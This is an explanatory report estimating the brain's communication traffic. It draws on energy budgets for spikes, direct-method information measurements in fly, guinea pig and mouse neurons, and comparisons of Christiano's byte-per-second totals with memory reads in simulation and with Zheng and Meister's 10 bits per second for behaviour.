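Lennie adapted the 2001 budget to human neurons, which are larger than a rat's and have more synapses. A single spike uses about 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of these, and carrying the spike along the axon accounts for 33%. Lennie then subtracted the energy used for resting potentials and housekeeping from the cortex's measured energy use and divided the remainder by the energy of a spike, which gave an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

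Lennie's best estimate of the average firing rate that the cortex's energy supply can sustain is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. It rises to 0.94 if each spike is assumed to use as little energy as is reasonable. Under the best-estimate assumptions, an average of 1.8, which is still within Grace's range, would make the cortex alone use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Lennie's calculation predates the correction for mammalian spikes. Reducing the energy of carrying a spike to match that correction raises the sustainable average to about 0.23, which is still toward the low end of Carlsmith's range.

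Neurons can fire up to 100 times per second for short periods, so at any given moment most axons carry far fewer spikes than they could. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, Lennie's energy budget allows only about one in 312 cortical neurons to send a strong signal simultaneously, with all the others silent. Laughlin and Sejnowski conclude that energy limits the brain's signal traffic, and that brains have adapted by representing information with few spikes.

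### What heavy use says about marginal value

AI Impacts used Lennie's figures to estimate that communication takes at least 10% of the brain's energy. It noted that spikes and resting potentials together use about 40%, and that axons account for about 30% of the energy of a spike. But the 30% applies only to spikes, which use 13% of the cortex's energy in Lennie's budget, so carrying spikes along axons takes only about 4%. The rest of the 10% has to come from the resting potentials of axons, which AI Impacts suspected were substantial but did not calculate.

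Lennie's measurements suggest that the group was right. An average human cortical neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and 10 millimetres of dendrite. Dendrites are three times as thick, but the axon still has over three times as much membrane. If all membrane leaks ions at the same rate, axons use about three-quarters of the energy that maintains neurons' resting potentials, or about 21% of the cortex's total energy use. Adding the energy for spikes brings the figure to about a quarter of the cortex's total. The assumption of equal leakage is crude, but axons would have to leak far less than dendrites to bring the figure below 10%.

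So AI Impacts' premise that the brain uses communication heavily holds, and its figure is probably too low. Its inference that a little more communication would therefore be very valuable is weaker. The wiring of grey matter is a good counterexample. Axons and dendrites are indispensable and fill more than half of the neuropil, yet at the 60% optimum, making them slightly thicker would not reduce delays.

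According to Laughlin and Sejnowski, a cortical synapse fails to release transmitter in response to 50% to 90% of the spikes that reach it, and these failures halve the energy use of grey matter. Because each neuron has so many synapses, the failures need not lose much information. If evolution tuned this failure rate, many of the missing releases would not have been worth the energy.

There is better support for the claim that communication using less energy would be valuable. Mammalian spikes let in little more sodium than they need, as one would expect if wasting energy had been a serious disadvantage. If energy is as limited as Lennie estimates, using less per spike would let existing axons carry more spikes, which would mean that energy is the limit rather than the wiring. Over half of a spike's energy goes to currents in the receiving neurons, so much of the saving might have to come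 from a part of the process that could equally count as computation.

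## Recordings from neurons: how much information a spike carries

If energy limits cortical neurons to an average of less than one spike per second, as Lennie calculated, how much information the brain transmits depends heavily on how much each spike carries. In theory, a neuron that fires once per second and times its spikes to the millisecond could carry about 11 bits per spike. Recordings from flies, rodents and monkeys mostly give 1 to 4 bits per spike, and the axons leaving the eyes of awake mice carry as little as 0.3 bits per spike.

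### The ceiling set by timing

Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, in bits. It limits how much information the signal can carry, because a fully predictable signal carries none.

To find the entropy of a spike train, divide time into slots of length dt, each short enough to hold at most one spike. If a neuron fires at random with an average rate r, each slot contains a spike with probability p = r × dt. The entropy of one slot is

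H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

When spikes are rare, the second part of this comes to about p × log2(e), where e is 2.718. Dividing the total by p, the average number of spikes in a slot, gives

entropy per spike ≈ log2(e / (r × dt))

At one spike per second and a precision of one millisecond, e / (r × dt) is 2,718, and its base-2 logarithm is 11.4 bits. Christiano's round figure of 10 bits omits the other 1.4 bits, which come from the receiver not knowing in advance how many spikes will arrive.

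| Spikes per second | Bits per spike, 1 millisecond precision | Bits per second | Bits per spike, 1 microsecond precision | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 1.5 | 24.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 81 | 18.1 | 181 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 469 | 14.7 | 1,473 |

Finer timing adds little information, since halving the length of the time slots adds only one bit per spike. A higher firing rate makes each spike less surprising, so a neuron that fires ten times per second can carry only about seven times as much information as one that fires once per second.

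Random firing is the least predictable pattern possible at a given average rate, so these figures are upper limits on the information spikes can carry. Any regularity in the spikes lowers their entropy, and any entropy that comes from noise in their timing carries no information.

### An early estimate of a neuron's capacity

In 1952, MacKay and McCulloch calculated the channel capacity of a link between two neurons, meaning the highest rate at which it could carry information reliably. Some models of the time treated the nervous system as a digital computer in which each neuron either spikes or doesn't in each time step. Successive spikes are at least a millisecond apart, so a neuron used in this way could send at most 1,000 bits per second.

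MacKay and McCulloch compared this with a code that uses the intervals between spikes. When one spike triggers another across a synapse, the delay varies with a standard deviation of less than 0.05 milliseconds, so they assumed that a receiver could distinguish intervals 0.05 milliseconds apart. If intervals range from 1 to 2 milliseconds, each spike can have one of 20 intervals and so carries log2(20), or 4.3 bits. The average interval is 1.5 milliseconds, which gives about 2,900 bits per second. Allowing longer intervals would put more bits into each spike but leave time for fewer spikes, and under these assumptions a maximum of 2 milliseconds gives the highest bit rate.

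Neurons cannot keep up the required 670 spikes per second for long. Capacity falls to about 1,090 bits per second if the minimum interval is 4 milliseconds, a more sustainable peak of 250 spikes per second. For a sensory fibre firing 50 times per second, MacKay and McCulloch let intervals vary from 4 to 36 milliseconds. That gives 640 possible intervals, so each spike carries 9.3 bits and the fibre carries just under 500 bits per second.

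These calculations assume that every interval is equally likely and unrelated to the one before, which MacKay and McCulloch thought very unlikely in practice. They wanted only to show that efficiency gives no reason to expect the brain to use a binary code. The later paper *Transmission of information by the axon* concluded that random intervals allow a higher rate than equally likely ones. With the same minimum interval and average firing rate, random intervals would raise the 9.3 bits to about 9.8.

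Such calculations depend heavily on the assumed code. *An Optimum Principle Predicts the Distribution of Axon Diameters* notes that early estimates ranged from 0.3 to 4,000 bits per second per cell.

### Measuring information without guessing the code

Experimenters can avoid assuming a code by showing an animal the same stimulus many times. Over a long, varied stimulus, a neuron produces many different patterns of spikes, and their variety gives the total entropy. When the stimulus repeats, the neuron's response at any given moment still varies somewhat, and this leftover variety is the noise entropy. The difference is the information that the spikes carry about the stimulus:

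information = total entropy − noise entropy

Suppose a neuron produces eight patterns equally often during a film, which makes the total entropy 3 bits. If the neuron responds to each moment of the film with one of two equally likely patterns, the noise entropy is 1 bit. The neuron then conveys 2 bits about the film. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the patterns mean.

In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998) applied this "direct method" to H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system. H1 fires more when the scene moves inward horizontally and less when it moves outward. They held a fly still in front of a screen showing a pattern of vertical stripes that moved left and right at random. Then they divided the recording into 3-millisecond slots and counted how often each "word", or sequence of slots with and without spikes, occurred.

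This method is difficult because there are so many possible words. At 40 spikes per second, a window of 100 milliseconds has about 200,000 likely words, and recording each of them once would take more than three hours. Strong and colleagues measured shorter words and extrapolated to longer ones. As a check, they calculated a lower bound on the entropy from how often the same word turned up twice.

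They found a total entropy of 157 bits per second, not far below the maximum of about 178 for random firing at 40 spikes per second. Half of the measured entropy was noise, and the remaining 78 bits per second were information, or 1.8 bits per spike. When they shortened the slots from 800 milliseconds, long enough for about thirty spikes, to 2 milliseconds, the total entropy rose about 40-fold. The information rose roughly in proportion, although Bialek (2002), in *Thinking about the brain*, mentions some levelling off at the finest timing.

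Half of the available entropy is a surprisingly large share, given how irregular neurons can look. Much of that irregularity depends on the stimulus. *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (de Ruyter van Steveninck et al., 1997) found that H1 fired erratically in response to steady motion, with a variance in spike counts about as large as the average count. Neurons in the mammalian cortex show similar variability. Changing motion produced much more repeatable spikes, which carried more than twice as much information as they would have with the variability seen during steady motion. Experiments with unchanging stimuli can therefore make neurons look far noisier than they normally are.

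For a more natural test, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues, in *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, took flies outdoors to where they had been caught. They rotated each fly along paths modelled on real flight and repeated a five-second segment 100 times. Measuring spike times to 0.2 milliseconds instead of 2 revealed almost a third more information, even though the motion contained almost nothing faster than 30 cycles per second. Sub-millisecond timing therefore does matter in this neuron. But a tenfold gain in precision raises the maximum information by 3.3 bits per spike, and the measured gain was slightly less than one bit for a whole window of about 25 milliseconds, so the neuron was using much less of its capacity at the finest scale.

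### The optic nerve

The mammalian eye is a convenient place to measure communication because all the information it sends to the brain passes through one bundle of axons. These axons belong to retinal ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina.

For *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from seven types of ganglion cell in isolated guinea pig retinas. They projected films that imitated eye movements, the animal's own motion and moving objects, repeating most of them 60 to 100 times. Using the direct method with 5-millisecond time slots, they found that the average cell of each type sent between 6 and 13 bits per second. Slowly firing cells carried up to 3.5 bits per spike, while the fastest-firing cells carried about 1.

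Each cell's information rate was about 26% of the ceiling for random firing at its own average rate. The rest of the ceiling was lost to regularities in the spikes (9%) and noise (65%). The 26% figure leaves out the capacity a cell loses by firing slowly. A guinea pig's optic axon carries about 1% or less of MacKay and McCulloch's limit of 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second.

The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 axons. Koch and colleagues multiplied the number of cells of each type by that type's information rate and got a total of 875,000 bits per second. Brisk-transient cells, whose strong bursts have attracted much of the research, contributed only 9%. Slower, more numerous cells sent most of the information. About 30% of the axons belonged to cell types the researchers had not identified, and they assigned these an average rate of 9 bits per second.

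A human optic nerve has around a million axons. If each carried information at the same rate as a guinea pig's, each eye would send about 8.75 million bits per second, which is the figure often quoted for the human eye. Koch and colleagues compare this to an Ethernet connection, which originally ran at 10 million bits per second.

*The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives a much lower estimate of 1 million bits per second leaving the retina, or about one per axon. It adds that only 10,000 bits per second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes a calculation by Zheng and Meister in which the cones, the eye's colour receptors, produce roughly 1.6 billion bits per second. Both estimates for the optic nerve are far lower because the retina heavily compresses the image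 before it enters the nerve.

The rate per axon also depends on the stimulus, which a single number for the optic nerve doesn't show. In studies collected by *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, rabbit ganglion cells sent 2 to 3 bits per second in response to flashing spots, while one group of guinea pig cells sent 21 in another experiment. *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve* (Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues, 2018) found that brighter surroundings make ganglion cells fire more and convey more information.

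Adding up the axons also counts some information more than once, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because neighbouring ganglion cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene. If two cells always fired together, the second would add no information, but the sum would count it in full. The true total for the guinea pig is therefore probably below 875,000 bits per second.

### Bits per spike change when the animal is awake

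An isolated retina may not behave like one in a living animal. In *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues (2023) recorded from the optic axons of head-fixed mice and compared the results with recordings from isolated mouse retinas. The stimulus in both cases was a flicker that filled the field of view.

| Condition | Average spikes per second | Median bits per spike | Median bits per second |
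|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated retina | 6.9 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Under isoflurane, an anaesthetic | 13.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Awake | 34.9 | 0.3 | 7.5 |

Neurons fired five times as fast in awake mice as in isolated retinas, but the information per second hardly changed. Multiplying the isolated retina's 2.3 bits per spike by the awake firing rate would give 80 bits per second, more than ten times the measured value. A bits-per-spike figure is therefore safe to use only with the firing rate from the same experiment.

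The whole screen has one brightness at a time, so the flicker cannot show how much the axons convey about shapes or positions. This limits what we can conclude about natural vision from the figure of 7.5 bits per second. The use of flicker does not explain the difference between awake and isolated retinas, since both received flicker.

The extra, seemingly redundant spikes could make the message much easier to read if the brain's receiving neurons add up their inputs with suitable weights. Boissonnet and colleagues tried to reconstruct the flicker in this way from the responses of several neurons. In about a third of the awake recordings, fewer than ten cells gave a fairly good reconstruction, while the isolated retinas needed at least about 30.

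### What is known about the cortex

The cortex matters most for an estimate of the brain's traffic, but its neurons are much harder to test in this way. An experimenter can control what an eye sees, but not everything that reaches a neuron in the cortex.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, avoided the problem by injecting current directly into neurons in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the main kinds of synaptic input with drugs, so any variation had to come from the neuron's own spike generation. When they repeated a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike varied by about 0.6 milliseconds from trial to trial, but that of the last varied by 31 milliseconds. With a fluctuating current, similar to what a neuron receives from thousands of synapses, spike timing stayed consistent across trials from start to finish.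 In the most reliable responses, almost every spike recurred at the same time to within a millisecond.

Cortical neurons can therefore time spikes with the precision assumed in the 1-millisecond column of the table above. Whether they do so in a working brain depends on the precision of their inputs, which this experiment replaced with an electrode.

Strong and colleagues also applied the direct method to a small set of recordings from motion-sensitive cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. Three minutes of data were enough to show that the cells carried about 2 bits per spike at a precision of 5 milliseconds. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, published in 2026, uses the same 2 bits per spike as a general rule.

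The rule may give too low a figure for the cortex as a whole, because a typical cortical neuron fires much less often than H1 and rarer spikes can carry more information. With slots of 5 milliseconds, a neuron that fires once per second can carry at most 9.1 bits per spike. It would carry 2.4 bits per spike if it were as efficient as the guinea pig's ganglion cells, and about 4.5 if it were as efficient as the fly's neuron. Work cited by Koch and colleagues found that fibres of the frog's auditory nerve sometimes reach about 90% of their capacity with natural sounds, and that efficiency would give about 8 bits. But a cortical neuron that fires a hundredth as often as a sensory neuron may not be as efficient.

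Firing rate alone is also an unreliable measure of how much information a neuron carries. *Information processing in the LGN* compares two kinds of cell in the part of the cat's thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the cortex. As the size of a flickering spot changed, the information rate followed the firing rate fairly closely in cells that respond to decreases in brightness, but the two rates often changed quite differently in cells that respond to increases.

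### From the axon to the synapse

The measurements above apply to spikes travelling along an axon. A synapse may pass on much less information, because cortical synapses often fail to release transmitter.

If a synapse of the neuron with 11.4 bits per spike passes on a quarter of the spikes at random, a missing spike at the receiver could mean either that the neuron was silent or that the synapse failed. The same entropy calculation then gives about 2.5 bits per spike sent, slightly less than a quarter of the original.

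The loss is much smaller for all the neuron's targets together. If ten of its synapses each fail three-quarters of the time, independently of one another, 94% of spikes get through at least one of them. A neuron with thousands of synapses can therefore transmit nearly all of its information to its targets as a group.

A receiving neuron's output depends on thousands of synapses. To measure the contribution of one synapse, London, Schreibman and colleagues (2002) proposed synaptic information efficacy, which is the information that the spikes arriving at that synapse have in common with the spikes the receiving neuron sends. This must usually be tiny. A neuron that fires once per second, with millisecond timing, sends at most 11.4 bits per second. If its 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receive independent signals, their contributions cannot add up to more than that, so the average synapse contributes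 at most about 0.001 to 0.01 bits per second.

Far more information therefore arrives at a neuron's synapses than survives in the spikes it sends. The neuron still needs its inputs to compute its output, just as someone adding a column of figures needs every figure to get a much shorter total.

### Noise that may be a signal

The direct method counts any variation between repeats as noise, but Bialek points out that some of it could carry information about something other than the stimulus. In the optic tract of mice, for example, Boissonnet and colleagues found that some cells' firing varied with the animal's running speed, and that firing also varied with pupil size. An experiment that ignored running speed and pupil size would count their effects as noise.

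The problem is likely to be worse in the cortex, where neurons respond to memory, attention and planned movements as well as to the senses. The information that spikes carry about a stimulus is therefore only a lower estimate of the total they carry.

The total entropy, including the noise, suits an estimate of the traffic in a faithful simulation, because a computer that reproduces every spike exactly has to handle all of it. For H1 that is 157 bits per second, or about 3.6 bits per spike. The lower figure of 78 bits per second is enough to convey what H1 conveys about motion, so it suits a comparison of what brains and computers can usefully communicate.

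### Patterns, bursts and the size of spikes

Spikes can carry more information together than separately. In another experiment with H1, *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports that a single spike conveyed 1.53 bits on average. At 37 spikes per second, independent spikes would have carried 56 bits per second, but the whole spike train carried 75. The gaps between spikes carried information of their own, which a method that examined one spike at a time would miss.

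Bursts, in which several spikes follow one another within milliseconds, make a spike train more predictable, which reduces its entropy, but also more repeatable, so less of it is lost to noise. In the guinea pig's retina the two effects nearly cancelled out. Brisk-transient cells, which fired the most bursts, lost 15% of their ceiling to regularity and 56% to noise. Local-edge cells, which fired few bursts, lost 4% to regularity and 69% to noise. Both types were left with a little under 30% of their ceiling.

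A spike could carry information in its size as well as its timing. MacKay and McCulloch left size out because it changes relatively slowly and so could add only a little information. The maximum gain also grows only with the logarithm of the number of sizes a receiver can distinguish, so four sizes would add at most two bits per spike.

### Why axons run below capacity

Optic axons could carry far more than 6 to 13 bits per second if they fired faster. Koch and colleagues suggest that energy is the reason they don't. Since bits per spike fall as firing speeds up, a bundle of slow axons needs fewer spikes than a bundle of fast ones to carry the same information. They compared three bundles that each carry 300 bits per second at an efficiency of about 30%. Dividing the total spikes by the rate per axon also gives the number of axons in each bundle:

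| Spikes per second in each axon | Bits per spike | Total spikes per second | Axons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 | about 140 | 36 |
| 8 | 1.8 | about 170 | 21 |
| 40 | 1.1 | about 270 | 7 |

The slowest bundle uses about half as many spikes as the fastest but needs five times as many axons. Koch and colleagues assumed that spikes account for most of the energy, but in the revised budget for the cortex, keeping cells charged between spikes takes about as much energy as the spikes do. A bundle with more axons could therefore lose much of its energy advantage unless those axons are thin.

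Axons are generally thin. Perge, Niven and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?*, surveyed 16 groups of fibres in guinea pigs, rats, monkeys, locusts and octopuses and found that thin axons were the most numerous. They could estimate average firing rates for nine of the groups. These ranged from about 1 spike per second in thin fibres to over 100 in thick ones, and diameter rose roughly in proportion to the rate.

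Because of that relationship, an axon needs much more volume and energy to carry information at a high rate. To double its information, it must more than double its firing rate, because each spike then carries less. If its diameter rises in proportion to its firing rate, its volume and energy use more than quadruple. Adding a second identical axon instead would only double the total volume and energy use. On this account, the nervous system should send information through many thin, slow axons wherever it can, and use thick ones only where the receiver could not easily combine a message from several slow channels.

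The awake mice are a problem for this argument. Their optic axons fired about 35 times per second but carried roughly as much information as isolated retinas sent using a fifth of the spikes. Boissonnet and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the retina minimises energy use. Saving energy may still favour thin axons overall, but it evidently does not keep every axon at the lowest firing rate that would carry the same information.

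It is also unclear whether fast firing requires a thick axon. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* reports that in the mouse optic nerve, large axons kept up rapid firing better than small ones, in which sodium built up and weakened the spikes. But *Importin 13-dependent axon diameter growth regulates conduction speeds along myelinated CNS axons* reports that the Mauthner axon, a very large fibre in fish, still followed stimulation at 1,000 pulses per second when a mutation made it thinner than normal. Related work suggested that in such large axons the myelin matters more than the thickness. The mouse and fish results may both be right, since the Mauthner axon is thick even after the mutation and the test used brief trains of pulses. Thick axons also conduct faster, so a fibre in the white matter could be thick for speed and carry very few spikes.

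## Adding up the brain's traffic in bits and bytes per second

If 1e11 neurons each send one spike per second, and each spike carries 10 bits, the brain's axons carry 1e12 bits per second, or about 125 gigabytes per second. A conventional computer simulating the same spikes might have to read nearly a thousand times as much from memory, because each spike reaches a thousand or more synapses and each synapse has its own weight.

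### Christiano's totals

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano estimates that about 1e9 bytes per second travel across the brain and about 1e11 travel between nearby neurons. By "nearby" he means a region in which each neuron could reach about 10 million others. With 1,000 to 10,000 outgoing synapses, an average neuron connects directly to at most one in a thousand of these. He expects larger amounts of traffic over very short distances but gives no number.

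The notes give the inputs without the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Almost every neuron sends spikes to its neighbours, so the short-distance total is roughly the total for all neurons:

1e11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10 bits = 1e12 bits per second = 1.25e11 bytes per second

For long distances, Christiano mentions the roughly 1e8 axons that cross the corpus callosum. At 10 bits per second each, they carry 1e9 bits per second, or 1.25e8 bytes per second. His total is eight times as large, so it must include other long fibres, such as those between distant areas of the same hemisphere.

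We can check this against the length of the brain's wiring, which AI Impacts estimated at Christiano's suggestion. Its *Transmitting fibers in the brain* puts the total length of long, myelinated fibres at 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres, based on a study that sampled white matter from preserved brains. It also estimates that the corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, each about 10 centimetres long. These total at most 25,000 kilometres, so most long-distance wiring must be elsewhere.

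If all the long fibres average 10 centimetres, the brain has 1.5 to 1.8 billion of them. At 10 bits per second each, they carry about 2e9 bytes per second, twice Christiano's figure. If they average only 5 centimetres, there are twice as many and they carry about 4e9 bytes per second. Christiano's long-distance total therefore looks somewhat low but roughly the right size. This check depends on the measured total length of the fibres, which AI Impacts could not confirm by a second method.

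Long connections carry about 1% of the traffic in Christiano's totals but make up about 20% of the brain's fibre length. Sending a bit across the brain takes much more fibre than sending it to a neighbour, since local connections average only 0.7 millimetres. A single total for the whole brain would not show this difference.

An average firing rate also hides differences between neurons. According to AI Impacts, 58% of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, and only 19% are in the cerebral cortex. Giving every neuron one spike per second therefore assigns most of the traffic to the cerebellum. The cortex's 16 billion neurons would send only about 2e10 bytes per second.

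### Deliveries and memory reads

Christiano counts each spike once, however many synapses it reaches. This is the right way to measure how much information one part of the brain can pass to another, because the copies of a spike add no information.

A network that distributes spikes must deliver every copy, so its workload depends on the number of deliveries. With 1e14 synapses each carrying one spike per second, there are 1e14 deliveries per second. AI Impacts' TEPS figure for the brain is a count of this kind. Converting deliveries into bytes would be misleading, because at 10 bits each they would total 1.25e14 bytes per second, nearly all of it repetition.

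A computer can also avoid sending most of the copies separately. If a neuron's 1,000 targets are spread over ten processors, the computer can send one message to each processor, which then copies it to the targets it holds. The traffic between processors then depends on how the simulation divides up the neurons as well as on the number of synapses.

Copying a spike does not remove the need to apply a different weight at each synapse. A conventional simulation stores the weights in memory and looks one up for every delivery. Christiano's notes contain no total for these lookups, so the following is a new calculation from the figures above. It assumes that a weight takes up one byte, as Carlsmith does when he compares the brain's memory with a computer's:

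1e14 deliveries per second × 1 byte = 1e14 bytes per second

This is 800 times the 1.25e11 bytes per second that the neurons send. Nearly all of the difference comes from fan-out:

bytes read ÷ bytes sent = fan-out × bytes per weight ÷ bytes per spike = 1,000 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 800

With 1e15 synapses, fan-out is 10,000 and the ratio is 8,000. The storage size of each weight matters less. Carlsmith cites a study that found at least 4.7 bits of information at each synapse, and storing weights at that precision would reduce the total only to about 6e13 bytes per second.

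The brain does not have to move this data, because a synapse's weight is a physical property of the synapse and is already where the spike arrives. The researcher Adam Marblestone similarly told Carlsmith that the brain keeps long-term memory and computation in the same place. The figure of 1e14 bytes per second therefore describes the demand on a computer that stores weights separately from its arithmetic units. It is relevant to choosing hardware for a spike-by-spike simulation, but it would greatly exaggerate how much information the brain communicates.

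### How the totals change with the assumptions

The table varies the firing rate, the information per spike and the number of synapses, but keeps 1e11 neurons and one byte per weight throughout. The fourth row uses Christiano's assumptions. Each delivery requires reading one byte, so the number of deliveries per second equals the number of bytes read per second.

| Spikes per second per neuron | Bits per spike | Synapses | Bytes sent per second | Deliveries, or bytes read, per second | Bytes read per byte sent |
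|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1e14 | 2.5e9 | 1e13 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1e14 | 1.25e10 | 1e13 | 800 |
| 1 | 2 | 1e14 | 2.5e10 | 1e14 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1e14 | 1.25e11 | 1e14 | 800 |
| 1 | 20 | 1e14 | 2.5e11 | 1e14 | 400 |
| 1 | 10 | 1e15 | 1.25e11 | 1e15 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1e15 | 2.5e11 | 2e15 | 8,000 |

The figures for bytes sent vary by a factor of 100 and those for bytes read by a factor of 200, but the lowest figure for bytes read is still 40 times the highest for bytes sent. Confusing the two causes a larger error than choosing the wrong firing rate.

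The firing rate is still the most important input to estimate well, because it changes both totals. Lennie's energy calculation suggests that the cortex's energy supply allows a rate close to 0.2 spikes per second. If neurons throughout the brain fired at about 0.2 spikes per second, Christiano's 10 bits per spike would give 2.5e10 bytes sent per second, and a simulation with 1e14 synapses would read 2e13. Both are a fifth of the figures for one spike per second.

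The rows treat firing rate and bits per spike as independent, but each spike can carry more information when spikes are rarer. If spikes are timed to the millisecond, cutting the firing rate tenfold, from 1 spike per second to 0.1, lowers the maximum information sent per second only about eightfold.

Recordings mostly suggest that a spike conveys closer to 2 bits than 10 about a stimulus. Ten bits is closer to the total variety in spike timing, including noise. Adding up neurons also double-counts information that neighbours share, so 1.25e11 bytes per second is better read as an upper estimate of useful information.

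### What the count leaves out

Christiano's short-distance total covers spikes, but signals also travel along dendrites as gradual changes in voltage. Such signals can carry much more information than spikes do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, work this out for a cone, one of the eye's colour receptors, which sends no spikes. Its voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, and it can follow changes of up to about 20 cycles per second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives

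20 × log2(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

If the dendrites of every neuron carried this much, their total would be about 3.4e12 bytes per second, 27 times as much as the axons carry. Dendrites may well differ from cones, and nobody has measured this total, but the example supports Christiano's expectation that there is more traffic at very short range.

Other channels probably add less, as Christiano expects from the brain's heavy investment in axons. Carlsmith's survey of these channels supports him for most of them:

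- **Diffusing chemicals.** Neuropeptides, a group of large signalling molecules, drift through the space between cells and often affect whole groups of neurons. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Their effects on the receiving cells begin slowly and then last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.
- **Electric fields.** The fields around active neurons change the voltage of their neighbours by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. These fields come from many cells at once and affect many cells at once, so they cannot carry separate messages to individual neurons.
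- **Glia.** The brain has about as many glia as neurons, but one estimate gives a non-neuronal cell only about 3% of a neuron's energy use. Astrocytes, the glia with the best evidence for a role in processing information, can respond about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons fire, although many of their signals take seconds.

Astrocytes' contribution to the total is the least certain. They can respond locally to activity at a single synapse, and one human astrocyte may touch about two million synapses. If those contacts acted as separate channels, their slow signals could still add up to a lot of traffic. Astrocytes' small energy supply makes this unlikely but does not rule it out.

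Carlsmith is also unsure about electrical synapses, where channels connect two cells directly. They pass signals in both directions, in a fraction of a millisecond, without needing a spike. One way to simulate them is to update each connection at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, an electrical synapse needs 1,000 updates per second, compared with one delivery per second at a chemical synapse. Electrical synapses would therefore make up most of the workload unless they were at least 1,000 times rarer than chemical ones. Neuroscientists generally think they are much less common, but Carlsmith gives no count.

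### Ten bits per second of behaviour

Zheng and Meister recently made a very different estimate, that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, the average typist, who types 51 words per minute according to The New York Times (2024), produces about 4 bits per second.

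To test whether slow fingers explain the result, Zheng and Meister looked at a competitor who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so taking one in that quickly requires 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Rates for other tasks range from 5 to 50 bits per second. The rate for speech is 39, but Zheng and Meister note that this figure still includes much of the redundancy of language.

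These rates count only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. Without a task to set a limit, the number of bits would keep growing as a person's movements were measured more precisely.

Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that the rates could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were included. Someone who talks while walking over rough ground is also controlling their balance and dozens of muscles, which a measure of their speech alone leaves out.

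On Christiano's assumptions, the brain's neurons send 1e12 bits per second, 100 billion times the rate of behaviour. The two figures are compatible because internal traffic includes every intermediate step, while the behavioural rate counts only the final choice. Zheng and Meister mention AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes in an image of 1.2 million bits and produces an answer of about 10 bits, but its 650,000 artificial neurons have to exchange many signals to get there, and the number of those signals can't be inferred from the size of the answer.

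Flies show a similar gap. Zheng and Meister calculated a behavioural rate of 0.62 bits per second from published measurements of how a tethered fly turns in response to a moving scene. A single neuron, H1, conveys information about this kind of motion at about 100 times that rate. A fly in free flight may have a higher behavioural rate, since the experiment measured only one kind of turn.

Zheng and Meister also claim that an average cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person. At their figure of 2 bits per spike, that requires about five spikes per second. They cite Lennie for a typical rate of a few spikes per second, but Lennie's best estimate of the sustainable average was 0.16 spikes per second. At that rate, a neuron would transmit about 0.3 bits per second, and even perfect use of millisecond timing would allow only about 2. The average cortical neuron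 therefore probably doesn't reach 10 bits per second, although active neurons can.

In their best-known comparison, they say the senses take in about 1e9 bits per second, 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The sensory figure also depends on where one measures. It comes from the maximum capacity of the cones in one eye. Using the roughly 1e7 bits per second that Koch and colleagues' results imply for the human optic nerve would reduce the ratio to about a million, which is still enormous. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists both estimates and notes that the figure of 10 bits per second for behaviour is contested too.

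Slow behaviour may mean that much of the brain's traffic is redundant. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles sensory and motor signals in parallel, from an "inner" brain, which makes one decision at a time. Researchers who study the prefrontal cortex, part of the inner brain, often describe the activity of millions of neurons with two or three variables. If that description were complete, adding up the spikes of those neurons would count the same information many times, and Christiano's total would be far too high for that region.

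Zheng and Meister suspect that the experiments are responsible, because an animal that repeatedly chooses between the same two options needs little complex processing. In ordinary life, people switch between small tasks several times a second, and controlling that switching might occupy many neurons. Recordings during more natural behaviour could show how much independent information the prefrontal cortex sends.

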